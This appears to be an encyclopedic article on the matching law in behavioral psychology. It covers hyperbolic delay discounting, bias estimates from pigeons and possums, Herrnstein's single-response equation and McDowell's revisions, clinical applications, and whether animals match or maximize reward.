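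The reversal also counts against the standard economic model of delay, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each second of delay: V = A × e^(−kD), where V is value and k sets how fast it falls. In that model, adding the same wait to both rewards multiplies both values by the same number, so it can't change which is greater.

But the ratio form has a defect of its own. It makes the value of a reward A/D, which is infinite when there is no delay. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur proposed a hyperbola instead:

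V = A/(1 + kD).

The added 1 keeps the value of an immediate reward equal to its amount. At long delays the 1 hardly matters, so value is nearly proportional to A/D. The table applies all three rules to Ainslie and Herrnstein's choice, using illustrative values of k and assuming that preference is proportional to value.

| Delays to the smaller and larger reward (seconds) | Share for the smaller reward, A/D | Hyperbola, k = 1 | Exponential, k = 0.25 |
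|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 4.01 | 99.5% | 71% | 58% |
| 2 and 6 | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 4 and 8 | 50% | 47% | 58% |
| 12 and 16 | 40% | 40% | 58% |

A/D and the hyperbola both produce a reversal, so Mazur needed a different test to separate them. He offered pigeons 2 seconds of food after a fixed delay or 6 seconds of food after an adjustable one, and looked for the pair of delays at which a bird chose both equally often. Under A/D, the larger reward's delay should then always be three times the smaller reward's, so it should be zero when the smaller reward is immediate. Under the exponential rule, it should be longer by a constant number of seconds. Under the hyperbola, setting 2/(1 + kD1) equal to 6/(1 + kD2) gives D2 = 3D1 + 2/k, a line that starts above zero and has a slope greater than 1. Mazur's birds produced a line of this kind.

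Green, Myerson and colleagues, in *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats*, later measured how much immediate food the animals treated as equal to a delayed amount. In both species, a hyperbola described how the food's value fell with delay, and the size of the delayed reward had no reliable effect on how steeply it fell. But people, at least when they choose between hypothetical sums of money, discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so amount and delay can't be separate factors in their choices.

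Even in pigeons, the hyperbola doesn't explain everything. In *Choice Between Rewards Differing in Amount and Delay*, Green and Snyderman offered 2 seconds of grain after a shorter delay or 6 seconds after a longer one. They lengthened both delays while keeping the ratio between them fixed. The extended equation depends only on ratios, so it predicts no change in preference, whatever the sensitivities. But preference for the larger reward fell when its delay was six or three times the shorter one, and rose when it was one and a half times as long. A hyperbola implies a fall in all three cases. The birds also had to peck for a while before each delay began, and that time may have influenced their choices too.

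### Bias as a measure of preference

The generalized matching law offers a way to measure differences between rewards that have no obvious unit, such as differences in taste. If two foods come equally often, in equal amounts and after equal delays, the bias term b must account for any lasting preference between them.

According to Mazur's textbook chapter *Choice*, Miller used pigeons' choices in 1976 to estimate the relative values of three grains. He set the value of buckwheat at 10, then estimated wheat at about 14 and hemp at about 9.1 from the birds' choices between each grain and buckwheat. He predicted that the birds would prefer wheat to hemp by 14 to 9.1, or about 1.5 to 1, and their choices came close to this. The test partly answers the charge of tautology because Miller used values inferred from earlier choices to predict a choice between foods he had not yet compared.

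A preference for one side can masquerade as a preference for one food, so researchers swap the foods between sides. Work on cows in 1979 led to an equation that splits the bias in two:

log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log(q1/q2) + log b,

where q1/q2 is the relative quality of the foods and b now covers only the animal's liking for a side. Suppose an animal responds 2 to 1 in favor of the left lever when food X is there, and 1 to 1 when X is on the right. Its liking for X adds to its liking for the left in the first arrangement and cancels it in the second. Dividing the first ratio by the second and taking the square root gives √2, so the animal prefers X by 1.41 to 1. It also prefers the left side by 1.41 to 1.

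In *Contingency Discriminability, Matching, and Bias in the Concurrent-Schedule Responding of Possums*, Bron, Sumpter and colleagues (2003) used this method with six brushtail possums, which pressed levers for food. Both levers had VI 40-second schedules with a 2-second changeover delay. One lever always produced a mixture of barley and carob. The other produced Coco Pops, coconut, or the same mixture with salt added to the barley. The barley was soaked and dried to salt it, which made it harder to chew, so one version of the mixture used barley that had been soaked and dried without salt.

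The possums were nearly indifferent between the mixture and Coco Pops, but clearly preferred the mixture to coconut. Barley with no salt or 2% salt produced little bias. With 4% and 6% salt, the average log biases toward the plain mixture were 0.10 and 0.16, or preferences of about 1.3 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. Results varied between possums, and the difference between 4% and 6% salt was not consistent.

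Bron and colleagues then varied the reward rates, with ratios as extreme as 8 to 1, and fitted the generalized law. Average sensitivity was between 0.51 and 0.55 for responses and between 0.88 and 0.96 for time. The response figures are low for a pigeon but closer to those of cows and goats. Salt did not consistently change sensitivity, and the bias against it did not depend systematically on the reward rates. Both results follow from the equation if quality and rate are separate factors.

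The size of the preference is much less certain than its direction. The bias against both salt levels was about 1.8 to 1 when estimated from the fitted lines, well above the estimates from equal schedules. The estimate also depends on which responses are counted. Presses during the changeover delay showed almost no preference, while presses after it showed a stronger preference than all presses combined. Hens showed the same pattern when researchers played sounds that made one option less attractive. Some researchers therefore argue for counting only the responses after the delay.

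The equation can also be used to express a taste as a ratio of reward rates. A possum should be indifferent between the two foods when a × log(R1/R2) cancels the bias. Based on the response figures for 6% salt, the salted food would have to come two to three times as often as the plain food to make up for the salt. Based on the time figures, it would have to come only 1.3 to 1.6 times as often. The method is useful for finding out which food or living condition an animal prefers, but the exact exchange rate shouldn't be trusted much.

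### Whether rate and amount act independently

Multiplying the factors assumes that each has the same effect whatever the others are. If tripling the amount of food doubles a bird's preference when the reward rates are equal, tripling the amount should also double the preference when one rate is nine times the other.

Results are less consistent for amount than for rate, even when only amount varies. Mazur's chapter describes some experiments in which choice matched amount closely and others in which animals substantially undermatched or overmatched. The meta-analysis *Testing the linearity and independence assumptions of the generalized matching law* (2011) examined five studies that varied amount over at least four levels. The generalized matching equation accounted for 77.1% of the variation, and the errors showed no pattern that would suggest a different curve.

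The same meta-analysis tested whether rate and amount affect choice independently, using six studies that combined different rate ratios with different amount ratios. The equation accounted for 90.1% of the variation, but choices were less extreme than predicted where the predictions were most extreme. This pattern came from one study, in conditions where rate and amount together favored one option by 63 to 1. Preference may have had no room to rise further in those conditions. The pattern disappeared when they were excluded, and the meta-analysis tentatively supported independence.

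Elliffe, Davison and Landon (2008) reached the opposite conclusion from a large experiment with five pigeons. The birds' sensitivity to rate changed with the amount ratio, and their sensitivity to amount changed with the rate ratio. But when the researchers compared equations, with a penalty for extra parameters, letting sensitivity to amount vary freely did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity for any bird. A more restricted version did for two of the five. Several other experiments have found that rate and amount act independently, and at least two more have not.

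Independence therefore seems to be a good approximation, though probably not exactly true. The interaction was statistically significant in Elliffe's pigeons, but so small that an equation without it did about as well for most of them.

### Food and water

All these versions of the law assume that the rewards are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other. Two kinds of grain are nearly substitutes, but food and water are not, because a thirsty animal can't replace water with dry food.

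Suppose a rat needs one food pellet for every sip of water, and each takes 10 lever presses on average. The rat divides its presses equally between the two levers. If the experimenter then raises the requirement for water to 40 presses, the rat must make four presses for water for every one for food to keep the same diet. Its response ratio changes from 1:1 to 4:1 in favor of water, while its reward ratio stays at 1:1, so no constant bias can fit both conditions. If both levers had given food, the rat would have done best to abandon the one that required 40 presses.

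*Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water* (1991) used VR schedules to vary the average number of presses per reward in this way, and measured how readily rats shifted their presses toward the lever that required fewer. Brain stimulation substituted for food or for water about as well as it substituted for itself, but food and water did not substitute for each other. A single scale of value like Miller's cannot account for this result. Comparing food and water separately with brain stimulation would give each a number, but those numbers could not predict how a rat would divide its effort between the two.

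## What does the law predict for a single behavior?

The original matching law covers only how an animal splits its effort between options. A pigeon that pecks two keys 2,000 and 1,000 times an hour satisfies it just as well as one that pecks them 20 and 10 times. In his 1970 review, Herrnstein extended the law to the absolute rate of a single behavior, such as pecking the only key in a chamber, by treating everything else the animal does as a second rewarded option.

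### From two options to one

Herrnstein had to give up his first proposal, that pigeons peck each key without comparing the two. When one key starts to pay more, they peck the other less, even though its own rewards haven't changed. He therefore made pecking proportional to a key's share of all the food:

B1 = kR1/(R1 + R2).

This equation works for two keys but not for one. With R2 at zero, the fraction is 1, so the bird should peck at the same rate, k, whether it gets ten rewards an hour or three hundred, but pigeons peck less when food is rare.

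Herrnstein blamed the assumption that a bird with one key has only one thing to do. Even in a bare chamber it can preen, scratch an itch or look around, and he supposed that such activities bring rewards of their own. Let B be the rate of pecking and Be the rate of everything else, with R and Re the rewards from each. If the bird matches strictly,

B/(B + Be) = R/(R + Re).

The bird is always doing something, so the total amount of behavior, B + Be, is fixed. Calling this total k and multiplying both sides by it gives

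B = kR/(R + Re).

Researchers call this curve Herrnstein's hyperbola. The constant k is the maximum response rate, which the animal would reach if it did nothing else. If a peck takes half a second, k is 120 pecks a minute, and ten seconds of preening counts as 20 pecks' worth of other behavior. Re is background reinforcement, the reward from every source except the behavior under study. It is measured in the same units as the reward for that behavior, so an Re of 10 means everything else is worth as much to the bird as ten food deliveries an hour.

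Researchers can't count the rewards of preening, so they usually estimate k and Re by fitting the curve to an animal's response rates at several reward rates. Re is then easy to read off the curve because, as *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* points out, it is the reward rate at which responding reaches half of k. Baum concludes that all behavior is choice, because no situation allows only one activity.

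### The same reward in a barren and a rich setting

The table shows what the equation predicts for an animal with a k of 100 responses a minute in two settings. One offers little else to do (Re = 10 an hour), and the other offers a lot (Re = 90).

| Rewards per hour for the response | Responses per minute, barren setting | Responses per minute, rich setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 75 | 25 |
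| 60 | 86 | 40 |
| 120 | 92 | 57 |
| 240 | 96 | 73 |

At 30 rewards an hour, the law predicts three times as much responding in the barren setting as in the rich one. Getting 75 responses a minute in the rich setting would take 270 rewards an hour. In both settings, each additional reward increases responding by less than the one before. In the barren setting, the first 30 rewards an hour produce 75 responses a minute, and the next 30 add only 11.

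Herrnstein used this flattening to explain why three decades of experiments with a single lever or key had found few interesting effects of reward. Experimenters wanted steady behavior, so they put hungry animals in empty boxes, where almost all the reward came from the response they were recording. R/(R + Re) was therefore already close to 1, and more food could hardly raise it. Two-key experiments avoid this problem because k and the total reward are the same for both keys, so they cancel when one key's response rate is divided by the other's.

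### How well the curve fits

Herrnstein tested the equation on data from six pigeons that Charles Catania and George Reynolds had put on VI schedules delivering from 10 to about 300 rewards an hour. With few exceptions, each bird's response rates lay on or near a curve of the predicted shape. The curve also fitted an experiment by Shin-Ho Chung with up to about 2,000 rewards an hour, but the estimated Re for Chung's birds was 180, well above the estimates for five of Catania and Reynolds's six pigeons. Under Herrnstein's interpretation, either Chung's birds got much more reward from sources other than pecking, or each of their food deliveries was worth much less.

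The hyperbola fits people's behavior at least as well as that of other animals. The psychologist J. J McDowell (1982), in *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect*, reported on 20 sets of data from people who pressed a button for money on VI schedules. The hyperbola accounted for 96% of the variation on average, compared with 90% in nine sets from pigeons and rats. For four people who worked in a small room, the estimates of Re were only 6 to 10 rewards an hour, about what one would expect where there was little else to do.

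A good fit is weak evidence for the theory, because many equations produce a curve that rises from zero and levels off. McDowell noted that an equation from a different theory was indistinguishable from Herrnstein's when fitted to data. A better test is to change the background reward and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. In one experiment, people were rewarded 70 times an hour for pressing the first of two buttons, while the rate for the second varied from 5 to 211 times an hour. People pressed the first button less as rewards for the second became more frequent. For the two people whose results McDowell shows, the equation accounted for about 97% of the variation.

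Catania had found the same thing in pigeons in 1963. Food from one key stayed at 20 rewards an hour while food from the other rose from 0 to 40. With the fitted values of k = 75 pecks a minute and Re = 9, the equation predicts that pecking on the unchanged key will fall from 52 a minute to 22, and the birds pecked at close to the predicted rates.

Catania then repeated the procedure with a light that came on when food was ready on the other key. The birds now pecked that key only about once per reward, which left them plenty of time for the unchanged key. They still pecked the unchanged key less as the other key delivered more food, nearly as before. This supports the idea that competing reward reduces a behavior even when the competing activity takes almost no time. But the result fits the derivation less well, because the birds pecked the signaled key far less than its share of the food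 would require, unless waiting for the light also counts as behavior toward that key.

The equation predicts behavior on VR schedules less well. In the equation, the rate of pecking depends only on the rate of reward, so a pigeon should peck equally fast on VI and VR schedules that deliver food equally often. Herrnstein's review describes two pigeons that Ferster and Skinner moved from a VI schedule to a VR schedule with the same number of pecks per reward. Each bird could have received food as often as before by pecking at its old pace, but one sped up and the other almost stopped.

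In Herrnstein's own equation, small changes in pecking rate die out on a ratio schedule. If food and background reward are equal and the bird pecks 10% faster, it gets 10% more food, which supports only about 5% more pecking. This contradicts his explanation that changes grow because faster pecking brings more food, and more food strengthens pecking further.

### Does k stay constant?

In Herrnstein's theory, k depends on the response and how long it takes. The size of the reward and the animal's hunger should affect only Re. If each reward becomes twice as valuable to the animal, the background is worth half as many of those rewards, so Re halves. The curve then climbs faster but levels off at the same height. Consistent with the prediction about Re, *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* reports that depriving animals of more food lowers the estimate of Re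 when they work for food.

The theory is most vulnerable in its claim about k. McDowell (1986), in *On the falsifiability of matching theory*, argued that Herrnstein's version requires k to stay the same when reward size changes, and that experiments had shown it does not. In one such experiment, eight people pressed a lever for rewards of a quarter of a cent to 35 cents each. The hyperbola fit the data well for seven of them, but k rose with the payment for all eight.

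*Reinforcer Magnitude (Sucrose Concentration) and the Matching Law Theory of Response Strength* (Heyman and Monaghan, 1994) offers the best defense of Herrnstein's original theory. In each session, seven rats worked for sugar water on five VI schedules, for five minutes each, and earned from about 20 to 700 rewards an hour. The experimenters changed the sugar concentration between sessions. Sweeter solutions raised response rates when rewards were infrequent but not when they were frequent, and k did not change, as Herrnstein's theory predicts. Heyman and Monaghan acknowledged that a similar study in 1978 had found otherwise.

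The rat experiment included very high reward rates, so it could measure the top of the curve well. But the curve appeared only at concentrations from 0.16 to 0.64 molar, a fourfold range, while the payments to people varied 140-fold. A small effect on k might not show up over the narrower range. People may also press a lever more briskly for 35 cents than for a quarter of a cent. A defender of the theory could call brisk pressing a different response with its own k, but the theory would become hard to test if its defenders kept redefining responses this way.

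McDowell's solution was to change the equation. In *On the Classic and Modern Theories of Matching* (2005), he called the classic theory "almost certainly false" and recommended building the single-response equation on the generalized matching law instead of strict matching. If B/Be = b(R/Re)^a and the total is still k, then

B = kR^a/(R^a + Re^a/b).

When a and b both equal 1, this is Herrnstein's equation, but there are good reasons to expect other values. In *Two Modern Developments in Matching Theory* (1989), McDowell observed that most choices outside the laboratory are between different behaviors or different rewards, which calls for a bias term, and that all choices tend toward indifference, which calls for a sensitivity below 1. Pecking for grain and preening differ in both behavior and reward, so strict matching between them would be surprising.

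McDowell argued that the revised theory predicts the changes in k that contradicted the old theory. A constant k can seem to change. For example, suppose an animal follows the revised equation with k = 100, a = 0.7 and Re = 40, and a larger reward raises b from 1 to 4.

| | Responses per minute at 20 rewards an hour | Responses per minute at 300 rewards an hour | k estimated from Herrnstein's equation |
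|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward (b = 1) | 38 | 80 | 87 |
| Large reward (b = 4) | 71 | 94 | 96 |

The true k is 100 in both rows. A researcher who drew Herrnstein's curve through the two points in each row would conclude that the larger reward had raised k from 87 to 96. The revised curve approaches its maximum more slowly than Herrnstein's, so fitting Herrnstein's curve gives too low a value for k, and the error is greater for the smaller reward.

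The revised equation should fit better whether or not the theory behind it is right, because it has three numbers to adjust instead of two. Re and b count as one number, since a single-response experiment can't separate them when they appear only in the combination Re^a/b. McDowell conceded in 2005 that researchers had not studied the revised theory extensively. That same year, Dallery, McDowell and another colleague compared the two theories in *A test of the formal and modern theories of matching*, using six people who worked for money on five pairs of concurrent VI schedules. The results favored the revised theory.

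In 2013 Caron called several of McDowell's analyses unsystematic or unreliable. McDowell replied in *Understanding matching theory and its application to data* (2013) that the criticisms rested on mistakes. He later rejected the revised theory too. In 2017 he and his colleagues reported an experiment that they believed had falsified matching theory and supported a different account, in which behaviors evolve by a kind of natural selection. The newer account still produces a similar curve. When *All Behavior is choice* (2020) applied it to single schedules, the behavior of simulated animals followed a hyperbola with an exponent, and the curve's parameters varied with the background reward.

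The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use k to measure physical ability and Re to measure motivation. If better rewards can raise k, a drug or disease that changes k may be affecting motivation as well. For trainers and therapists, the more important prediction is that a behavior depends on the rewards for all other activities, which holds in both versions of the equation.

### Uses in training and treatment

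Under the older view of reinforcement, a therapist who wanted less of a behavior would punish it or stop rewarding it. McDowell's 1982 paper adds two methods that leave the behavior's own rewards unchanged. The therapist can reward an alternative, or provide rewards that the person gets whatever they do. Both raise Re. In the earlier table, when a behavior earns 30 rewards an hour, raising Re from 10 to 90 cuts its rate by two thirds.

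Free rewards count as background for every behavior in the setting, so they may reduce desirable behavior along with the problem behavior. They must also arrive whether or not the problem behavior occurs, or they may strengthen it. The free reward also has to be a reasonable substitute for the one that maintains the behavior. Free water, for example, may make an animal eat more dry food and work harder to get that food.

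Therapists often choose an alternative that a child can't do at the same time as the unwanted behavior, such as sitting at a desk to do arithmetic instead of wandering around. McDowell considered this incompatibility trivial because the child can get up at any moment. He argued that success depends on how much more reward the arithmetic brings than the wandering.

The equation also explains how the same reward can become less effective when other rewards improve. A dog that comes for a biscuit in the kitchen may ignore the same biscuit in a park full of smells and other dogs, because the competing rewards are better there. The owner might mistake this for stubbornness. To compete with the park, the owner could offer better food, reward the dog more often or practice somewhere duller.

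For the same reason, a new reward program can weaken good behavior that it doesn't cover. Removing a reward can strengthen other behavior. In a case from 1972, a preschool boy talked more with other children after his teacher stopped rewarding him for talking to her.

In a rich setting, shifting rewards from other activities to a desired behavior increases it more than adding the same number of new rewards. Suppose the behavior earns 30 rewards an hour and everything else earns 90, so the behavior runs at 25% of its maximum. Adding 30 new rewards an hour for the behavior would raise it to 40%. If those 30 were instead taken from the other activities, the behavior and everything else would each earn 60, and the behavior would reach 50%.

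The classroom experiment in McDowell's paper has a stronger design than his individual cases. In sessions 9 to 25 and again in sessions 41 to 46, five fifth-grade boys could earn points for correct answers on a reading test and exchange them for other rewards. When the boys could earn points, their disruptive behavior declined, although nobody had told the teacher to respond to it differently. Because the researchers withdrew the points and then restored them, the improvement is less likely to be due to chance than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

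In McDowell's own clinical case, a 22-year-old man with a mild intellectual disability had episodes of defiance almost daily, some of which ended in assault. His parents' attention seemed to reward the episodes, but ignoring him risked violence, and they were reluctant to enforce time-outs. McDowell therefore let him earn points, exchangeable for money, for hygiene, work and education tasks unrelated to the defiance. Over the first eight weeks the episodes fell by about 80%, to roughly one a week. For the next six weeks he also lost points for each episode, which made little further difference.

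The equation predicts this result, but McDowell did not report withdrawing the points to see whether the episodes returned. Something else in the man's life could have changed at the same time, or the tasks may have kept him busy and given his parents fewer occasions to argue with him.

McDowell also fitted the hyperbola to a problem behavior in its natural setting. An otherwise healthy 11-year-old boy scratched himself until he was injured, and earlier work had shown that his family's reprimands were rewarding the scratching. Before any treatment, observers counted scratches and reprimands during four periods of 20 to 30 minutes while the family watched television in the living room. The curve accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scratching, with a k of 256 scratches an hour and an Re of 50 reprimands an hour. With those values, the curve predicts about 1.9 times as much scratching at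 60 reprimands an hour as at 20.

These observations are correlational. Nobody varied the reprimands, and a boy who scratches more gives his family more to reprimand, so the two counts would probably rise together even if reprimands had no effect. Four points are also very few for fitting a curve with two free parameters. The earlier evidence that reprimands rewarded the scratching supports a causal link better than the near-perfect fit does.

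Kronfli and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing what parents did. According to the 2026 paper *Within-Session Matching Analyses*, parents in their study at first reinforced problem behavior more than appropriate behavior, and their children showed more problem behavior. After training, both patterns reversed, and children improved more when their parents had shifted their rewards further. But the data did not allow separate estimates of sensitivity and bias for each child, so some children may have responded differently from the average.

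In their 2026 paper, Taylor, Tevis and Morris used the generalized matching law to measure whether better rewards changed how children divided their time. Six of the seven children had autism and one had a global developmental delay. The data for three of the children came from an earlier study, which the researchers reanalyzed. A line of tape split a playroom in two, with toys on both sides and a therapist on one. The therapist changed sides every two minutes during each eight-minute session and offered comments, praise and play only when the child was on the same side. In the second phase, the therapist also offered favorite activities, such as tickling, spinning or tossing a ball. The four new children had chosen theirs in a preference test.

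The researchers compared each child's last session before the favorites were introduced with the first session that included them. For five 90-second stretches of each session, they plotted how the child split time between the two sides against how the therapist did.

| Average for the seven children | Last session before | First session with favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the therapist's location (a) | 0.01 | 0.37 |
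| Preference for one side of the room (size of log b) | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Variation accounted for (R²) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The averages conceal large differences between children. One boy's sensitivity rose from 0.03 to 0.69, while another's rose only from 0.02 to 0.13. The estimates are also unstable because each session had only five points. One child never changed sides in his last session before the favorites, yet the fit gave an R² of 0.6. The sensitivities aren't comparable to the usual 0.8 for laboratory animals either, because the researchers used the time the therapist was available on each side instead of the rewards the child obtained.

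This was an experiment, since the researchers controlled both the therapist's movements and the introduction of the favorites. They also introduced the favorites after different numbers of sessions for different children, to check whether the children were simply getting used to the therapist. But the improvement mostly didn't last in the four new children. In their first session with favorites, two of them spent about 70% of the time on the therapist's side, but one then went back to about 50% and the other rarely exceeded 55%. A third had some very sociable sessions, though none beyond the range she had already shown, and the fourth stayed near 50% or below throughout.

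## Does matching earn the most reward?

Matching earns the most reward in some situations and falls well short in others. On two VI schedules, the arrangement Herrnstein used in 1961, a pigeon that matches collects about as much food as it can get. When one schedule is VI and the other is VR, a pigeon that matches can miss a third of the food it could get. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists used arrangements like this to test whether animals match or maximize.

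### Feedback functions

A feedback function describes how the reward an animal obtains depends on how it divides its effort. Prelec and Herrnstein (1978), in *Feedback Functions for Reinforcement*, treated it as one half of a loop. Behavior determines reward through the schedule, and reward determines behavior through the matching law, so behavior should settle where both relationships hold. They tested this by switching pigeons between three options and two. Equations combining the feedback functions with the matching law approximately predicted how the birds redistributed their pecks.

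The feedback function is a straight line on a VR schedule, but on a VI schedule it rises steeply and then levels off once the bird is collecting nearly every reward.

Matching depends on an option's return, or reward per unit of effort. Maximizing depends on the marginal return, the extra reward that a little more effort would bring. If one option has a higher marginal return than another, the animal can earn more by shifting effort to it, so total reward peaks when the marginal returns are equal. The two returns are the same on a VR schedule, but on a VI schedule the marginal return is lower than the return, often by a large factor.

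### Why paired VI schedules hide the difference

Suppose an animal makes one choice per trial. On each trial, an empty VI-like option sets up a reward with probability s, and the reward waits until the animal next chooses that option. The animal chooses it with probability p on every trial, whatever it did before. If n trials have passed since the last choice of the option, the chance of finding a reward there is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Averaging over all the possible gaps gives

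return = s/(s + p − sp).

Income per trial is p times the return, or sp/(s + p − sp). The marginal return is the slope of this income as p increases:

marginal return = s²/(s + p − sp)² = return².

With two such options, the marginal returns are equal when the squares of the returns are equal. Returns can't be negative, so the returns must also be equal, which is the matching condition. The fixed division that earns the most is therefore the one that matches.

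For example, suppose one option sets up rewards on 20% of trials and the other on 10%. An animal that chooses the richer option 69% of the time gets 0.265 rewards per choice from each option, or 26.5 rewards per 100 trials. Choosing between them at random with equal probability earns 25.8. The proof covers only animals that choose as if by tossing a weighted coin, and a regular pattern can do better. Strict alternation between these two options earns 27.5 rewards per 100 trials, even though the returns per choice are unequal, at 0.36 and 0.19.

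Since both rules predict nearly the same behavior on paired VI schedules, the classic experiments can't show which one pigeons follow. But Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gave a reason to doubt that maximizing explains their behavior. He considered a bird making 100 pecks a minute on VI 3-minute and VI 6-minute schedules. If it matches, it earns 29.56 rewards an hour. If it divides its pecks evenly, it earns 29.51, a loss of about one reward in 20 hours. Even a bird that prefers the poorer key by 2 to 1 gets 99.3% of the maximum.

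Chance alone makes the hourly total vary by about five rewards, so a bird would need hundreds of hours to learn which division of its effort earned the most. Many animals start to match within a session or two. They could learn to match that quickly by comparing the two keys, which give about 20 and 10 rewards an hour.

### A VI schedule beside a VR schedule

The two rules lead to different choices when one option is a VR schedule. If each VR choice is rewarded with probability v, its return and marginal return are both v. A matching animal chooses the VI option until the return there has fallen to v. A maximizing animal stops sooner, when the square of the VI return has fallen to v. If v is 0.01, the maximizing animal is rewarded on 10% of its VI choices, ten times the rate on the VR option. Relative to matching, it has a bias of 10 toward the VR schedule.

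Prelec illustrates the conflict with two options. Option A has a constant 3% chance of paying when chosen. On each trial, option B has a 2% chance of setting up a reward, which it holds until B is chosen. Prelec compares global maximization, which earns the most over the long run, with matching and momentary maximizing. Momentary maximizing means always choosing the option more likely to pay on the next response. Right after a choice of B, B's chance of paying is 2%, so A is better. One trial later, B's chance is 3.96%, so B is better. Momentary maximizing therefore leads to strict alternation between A and B.

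The table adds two coin-tossing animals and one that never chooses B.

| Strategy | Share of choices to B | Chance that a choice of B pays | Rewards per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve choices of A, then one of B | 8% | 23.1% | 4.55 |
| Best weighted coin | 10% | 17.3% | 4.40 |
| Strict alternation | 50% | 4.0% | 3.48 |
| Matching by weighted coin | 66% | 3.0% | 3.00 |
| Only A | 0% | – | 3.00 |

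The matching animal gains nothing from having option B, because it chooses B so often that B yields no more reward per choice than A. Even if B sets up rewards with a probability of 2.5% instead of 2%, the animal chooses B 83% of the time and still earns 3.00, while choosing with the best weighted coin now earns 4.75. Prelec proved more generally that the other schedules can't change a matching animal's total reward as long as it keeps using a VR schedule and its overall rate of responding stays the same.

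Matching can lose a similar share of the reward when choosing one option lowers the returns on both. *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* (Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung, 2009) describes a model of addiction in which past drug use makes both the drug and everything else less enjoyable. If a person has used the drug on a fraction p of recent occasions, using it again is worth 0.9 − 0.7p and doing something else is worth 0.5 − 0.2p. Matching occurs where these values are equal, at p = 0.8, and every choice is then worth 0.34. The average value per choice is highest at p = 0.2, where it reaches 0.52.

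A person at p = 0.2 would have trouble staying there, because the next use of the drug is worth 0.76 and the alternative only 0.46. Loewenstein and his colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma among a person's successive choices. Taking the drug is worth more at each choice, but the person would do better overall by usually choosing the alternative. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from drug users. In another constructed task, from Sakai and Fukai, matching earns 0.25 rewards per choice, while choosing at random with the best fixed probabilities earns 0.45.

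### What pigeons did

Two variable-ratio schedules show whether pigeons can find the better option when its return stays fixed. In *Maximizing and Matching on Concurrent Ratio Schedules*, Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) found that pigeons usually, though not always, earned the most food per peck. When one schedule required fewer pecks per reward, maximizing meant using only that one, and the birds generally did. Exclusive choice also satisfies the matching law, so these schedules can't distinguish matching from maximizing.

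In 1979 Herrnstein and Gene Heyman paired VI schedules with VR schedules. The four pigeons matched, with a bias of 1.8 toward the VR key measured in pecks and a slight bias toward the VI key measured in time. Three of the conditions used a VR 30 schedule, where maximizing requires a bias of about √30, or 5.5. By Prelec's account, the pigeons gave up an average of 60 rewards an hour, or 30% of their total rate.

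Those three conditions also tested the prediction that a better VI schedule brings a matching bird no extra food. When the VI schedule offered 90, 120 and 240 rewards an hour, the two birds that made substantial use of the VR key earned average totals of 269, 249 and 271 an hour. Their total was therefore only two rewards an hour higher at the richest VI schedule than at the poorest, although they would have collected many of the extra 150 if they had kept pecking as before. The other two birds rarely or never pecked the VR key, and their totals rose with the VI schedule. This is consistent with the prediction, which applies only while a bird uses both keys, but it leaves only two birds as evidence.

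Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on Concurrent Interval-Ratio Schedules*, repeated the experiment and again reported matching. But a computer simulation in *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* produced matching whatever preference its programmers specified. This casts doubt on what such results show, because it suggests that the birds' preferences could have determined the reward ratios instead of the other way around.

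This can't apply to strict matching, because only one division makes the returns equal on a given VI–VR pair. It is a valid concern for fits that allow a bias, since rewards on a VR schedule automatically rise and fall with responses. But it doesn't explain why the birds left so much food uncollected.

James Mazur tested matching against maximizing in 1981 without using a VR schedule. A single timer assigned each opportunity for food to one of two keys, then stopped until the pigeon took it. A pigeon therefore had to keep checking both keys to keep the timer running. When Mazur made one key less likely to give food, a pigeon still had to check it often to get the most food overall. The pigeons instead shifted toward the other key, as matching predicts, and lost food as a result.

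Pigeons also peck more than a maximizer would when they have only one VI key. Prelec calculated that a bird pecking 72 times a minute on a VI 5.4-minute schedule would have needed more than 150,000 additional pecks to gain one more reward. If the bird was maximizing, it should have kept up the same pace on a VR 150,000 schedule, where each reward would take about 35 hours of pecking. Matching predicts that pace on a VR schedule that requires only about 400 pecks per reward.

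In the 1970s, William Vaughan developed a "linear" VI schedule, on which rewards accumulate at a steady rate and each peck collects one if any are waiting. With one new reward a minute, a bird can get all the food by pecking once a minute, so the marginal return on further pecks is zero. Vaughan's six birds still averaged 65 pecks a minute, about the same as pigeons on an ordinary VI schedule.

### Leisure and effort

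Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio proposed in 1976 that animals behave as if they maximize their overall rate of reward. Later versions of the theory replaced reward with value, which also includes leisure (anything the animal does besides working and eating). In 1980 Rachlin, Kagel and Battalio argued that a VR schedule leaves less leisure for the same amount of food, so a bird that values leisure should favor the VI schedule. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, concluded that leisure had confounded the VI–VR tests cited as evidence against maximizing.

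Prelec replied that leisure can affect how much a bird works, but not how it should divide that work between the keys. If the bird moves one peck from the VI key to the VR key, it gets more food for the same number of pecks and has as much leisure as before. However much it values leisure, it should keep moving pecks until the marginal returns on the two keys are equal. If pecks on the VI key take longer, as the data suggested, the bird has even more reason to move them, because it gains leisure as well as food.

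This argument against the theory would fail if birds valued leisure during VI work differently from leisure during VR work. But their preferences would then depend on the schedule, and the theory can use an animal's behavior on one schedule to predict its behavior on another only if the animal's preferences are the same on both.

Kagel, Battalio and Green suggested in 1983 that each additional peck takes the bird more effort than the one before. In *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory* (1983), Prelec pointed out that this helps only if the effort builds up separately on each key. Dividing the same number of pecks unequally between the keys would then be more tiring than dividing them equally, and he saw no reason why it should be.

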